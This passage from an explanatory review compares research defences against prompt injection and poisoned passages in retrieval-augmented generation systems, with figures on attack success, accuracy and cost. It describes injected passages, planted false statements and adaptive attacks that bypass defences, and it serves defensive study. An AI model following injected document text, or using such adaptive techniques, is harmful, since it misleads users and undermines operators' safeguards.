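Suppose the search step returns nine clean passages about the canal and one injected passage. Nine answers contain "1869". The tenth may follow the injected text, but each of its keywords counts only once, however often it is repeated. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3, so the threshold is min(0.2 × 10, 3) = 2. The software keeps "1869" and discards the attacker's keywords. With five passages, the threshold would be min(0.2 × 5, 3) = 1, and the attacker's keywords would remain.

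A second version combines the answers one token at a time. It adds the probabilities that the separate runs assign to each possible next token and chooses the token with the highest total. Each run can contribute at most 1 to a token's total, which limits the influence of a single injected passage.

These limits make it possible to prove that some answers will be correct whatever the injected passage contains. In the simplest case, a multiple-choice question decided by majority vote, an attacker who controls one passage cannot change the result if the clean passages put the right answer more than one vote ahead. With one injected passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, but only 26% to 38% of open-ended short-answer questions. The method gives no guarantee if half the passages are injected.

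The guarantee covers the worst case, and actual attacks did less damage. On NQ, injected instructions succeeded against Llama 2 7B in 93% of cases without the defence, 10% with the keyword version and 6% with the token version. The share of correct answers rose from 2% without the defence to 55% with the keyword version and 51% with the token version. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. Ten passages do not take ten times as long, because each run processes much less text.

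Separation works badly when no single passage contains the answer. Suppose a user asks whether an engineer was still alive when the Suez Canal opened. One passage gives the year of the opening and another gives the year of the engineer's death. A model that reads them separately may answer "I don't know" both times. Reading passages in larger groups would let it combine facts, but each injected passage would then influence a larger share of the answers.

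Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) later ran the keyword version on HotpotQA, whose questions often need several passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without any attack.

| Model | Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | HotpotQA | 57 | 78 | 54 |
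| Mistral Nemo 12B | NQ | 70 | 69 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 38 | 71 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ | 70 | 71 | 61 |

Both models lost more on HotpotQA than on NQ. On HotpotQA, Mistral Nemo did slightly better with no passages than with RobustRAG. Zhou and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully, but we would expect this pattern from RobustRAG's design.

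TrustRAG first looks for clusters of suspiciously similar passages, then has the model compare the remaining passages with what it learned in training. The clustering step does little against a single injected passage. With both steps, injected instructions succeeded against Mistral Nemo on HotpotQA in 9% of cases, compared with 25% for RobustRAG, and accuracy without an attack stayed at 78%. This approach suits the canal question because most models probably learned the answer in training. It should help less with recent events or a company's private files, about which the model learned little in training.

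### Blocking attention between passages

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) presents SDAG, a method that keeps all the passages in one prompt but limits which tokens can attend to one another. A token in a retrieved passage can attend to the operator's instructions and to earlier tokens in its own passage, but not to other passages. Tokens in the question and reply can still attend to everything before them, so the model can combine facts from different passages at that stage.

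The tests used false statements, not commands. The table shows the results for Llama 8B, in percent, with one to three injected passages in the prompt. Each question set had 1,000 questions.

| Question set | Injected | k | Correct, ordinary | Correct, SDAG | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, SDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 1 | 5 | 33 | 37 | 41 | 17 |
| NQ | 1 | 10 | 35 | 37 | 36 | 10 |
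| NQ | 2 | 5 | 25 | 23 | 52 | 39 |
| NQ | 3 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 55 | 43 |
| HotpotQA | 1 | 5 | 15 | 23 | 68 | 41 |
| HotpotQA | 1 | 10 | 18 | 26 | 66 | 28 |

With one injected passage, SDAG substantially reduced the attack success rate and improved accuracy even on HotpotQA. Accuracy rose much less than the attack success rate fell, because the model often gave a wrong answer other than the attacker's. With two or three injected passages, SDAG still reduced the attack success rate but did not improve accuracy on NQ.

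Dekel and colleagues argue that SDAG helps because ordinary attention lets an injected passage alter the model's representation of the clean ones, but this cannot be the whole explanation. In their main tests with one injected passage, that passage came last, just before the question, where the causal mask already prevents it from altering earlier passages. SDAG may have helped in those tests by stopping the injected passage from attending to the clean ones, or by changing how the clean ones affected each other. The researchers report similar results with the injected passage at the beginning or in a random position.

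They also found that false passages were more effective when their vectors were closer to those of the clean passages. With SDAG, attacks on NQ using the closest of five candidate passages succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 15% for the most distant. Like MINE, SDAG is therefore weaker when the attacker's text resembles the clean evidence.

When there was no attack, SDAG lowered accuracy because the models had not learned to use this attention pattern. Brief further training restored the lost accuracy. The method requires control over the attention mask, so operators who use a model through a company's API cannot apply it.

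### Hiding the user's question

*Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025) separates the user from the model that writes the answer. A highlighter reads the question and the documents and selects relevant extracts. A summariser receives only those extracts and turns them into an answer. The software checks that every extract is an exact, continuous piece of a document and meets a minimum length in words.

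This design protects against a malicious user and assumes the operator has checked all the documents. Cherubin and Paverd submitted, as user questions, 1,028 prompts that had succeeded in an earlier prompt-injection contest. An ordinary system made the forbidden tool call in 81% of cases and the highlighter alone in 93%. The full system never made it, because the attacker's words did not reach the summariser.

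In the canal example, by contrast, the user is honest and the injected text is in a document. If the highlighter selected the weapon request, the software would pass it on because it is an exact extract. The summariser's prompt would then contain the request without the user's question to compete with it. Hiding the question could make this kind of attack easier, although Cherubin and Paverd did not test this.

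On ordinary questions, the most accurate version answered 95% correctly on one question set and 89% on another, compared with 94% and 86% for a normal system. But it took 8.66 seconds per question instead of 0.78, and it declined only 1% of the questions the document could not answer, compared with 24% for the normal system. Versions with a small extraction model took about two seconds but were much less accurate.

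Questions that require reasoning across sources are also a problem. If a user asks for the total of annual leave and public holidays, the highlighter can select both figures, but the summariser gets no indication that it should add them. The paper suggests giving the summariser a little more information, such as whether the question calls for a yes or a no.

### Adaptive attacks, accuracy and cost

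The defences faced different attacks on different models, so the table does not rank them. For each defence, it gives the result that best indicates how well that defence would resist a determined attacker.

| Defence | Result against a determined attacker | Accuracy without an attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign | 1% and 8% success for optimised text on two models | Little change | Requires retraining |
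| Delimiters or repeated question | Over 95% success for adaptive text | No comparable figure | A few extra tokens |
| MINE | 23.20% success on long texts, 4.76% on short ones | 92.22%, against 92.51% without it | An embedding step before each answer |
| RobustRAG | Guaranteed correct answers for 26–38% of short-answer questions | 54% on HotpotQA, against 71–78% without it | 1.16–3.65 times the response time |
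| SDAG | Better than ordinary attention in two adaptive tests | Lower until further training | Requires control of the attention mask |
| Highlight & Summarize | No test with planted documents | Similar in its best version | About 11 times the response time in that version |

Of these defences, only RobustRAG has a guarantee against planted passages that holds whatever the attacker writes. The proven limits on an attacker's control in Highlight & Summarize apply to malicious users, not to planted documents. The other results show how well a defence did against the attacks researchers tried, and such results have often not held up. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study that bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and another that bypassed all eight defences it evaluated.

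An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. In the web-agent study's tests, an attacker could query the defended system for up to ten rounds and revise the attack after each reply. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. Someone who plants a page for a RAG system might not see the replies, but can plant many versions or wait for many users to ask about the canal.

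Operators can also combine defences. Dekel and colleagues added SDAG to RAGDefender, a filter that checks for similarities between injected passages. With three injected passages among ten on NQ, attacks using false statements succeeded in 43% of cases with SDAG alone, 20% with the filter alone and 14% with both. Combining them lowered accuracy to 34%, from 38% with the filter alone. With a single injected passage, adding the filter to SDAG left the success rate at 17% with five passages in total and reduced it from 10% to 6% with ten. Accuracy fell from 37% to 31% in both cases.
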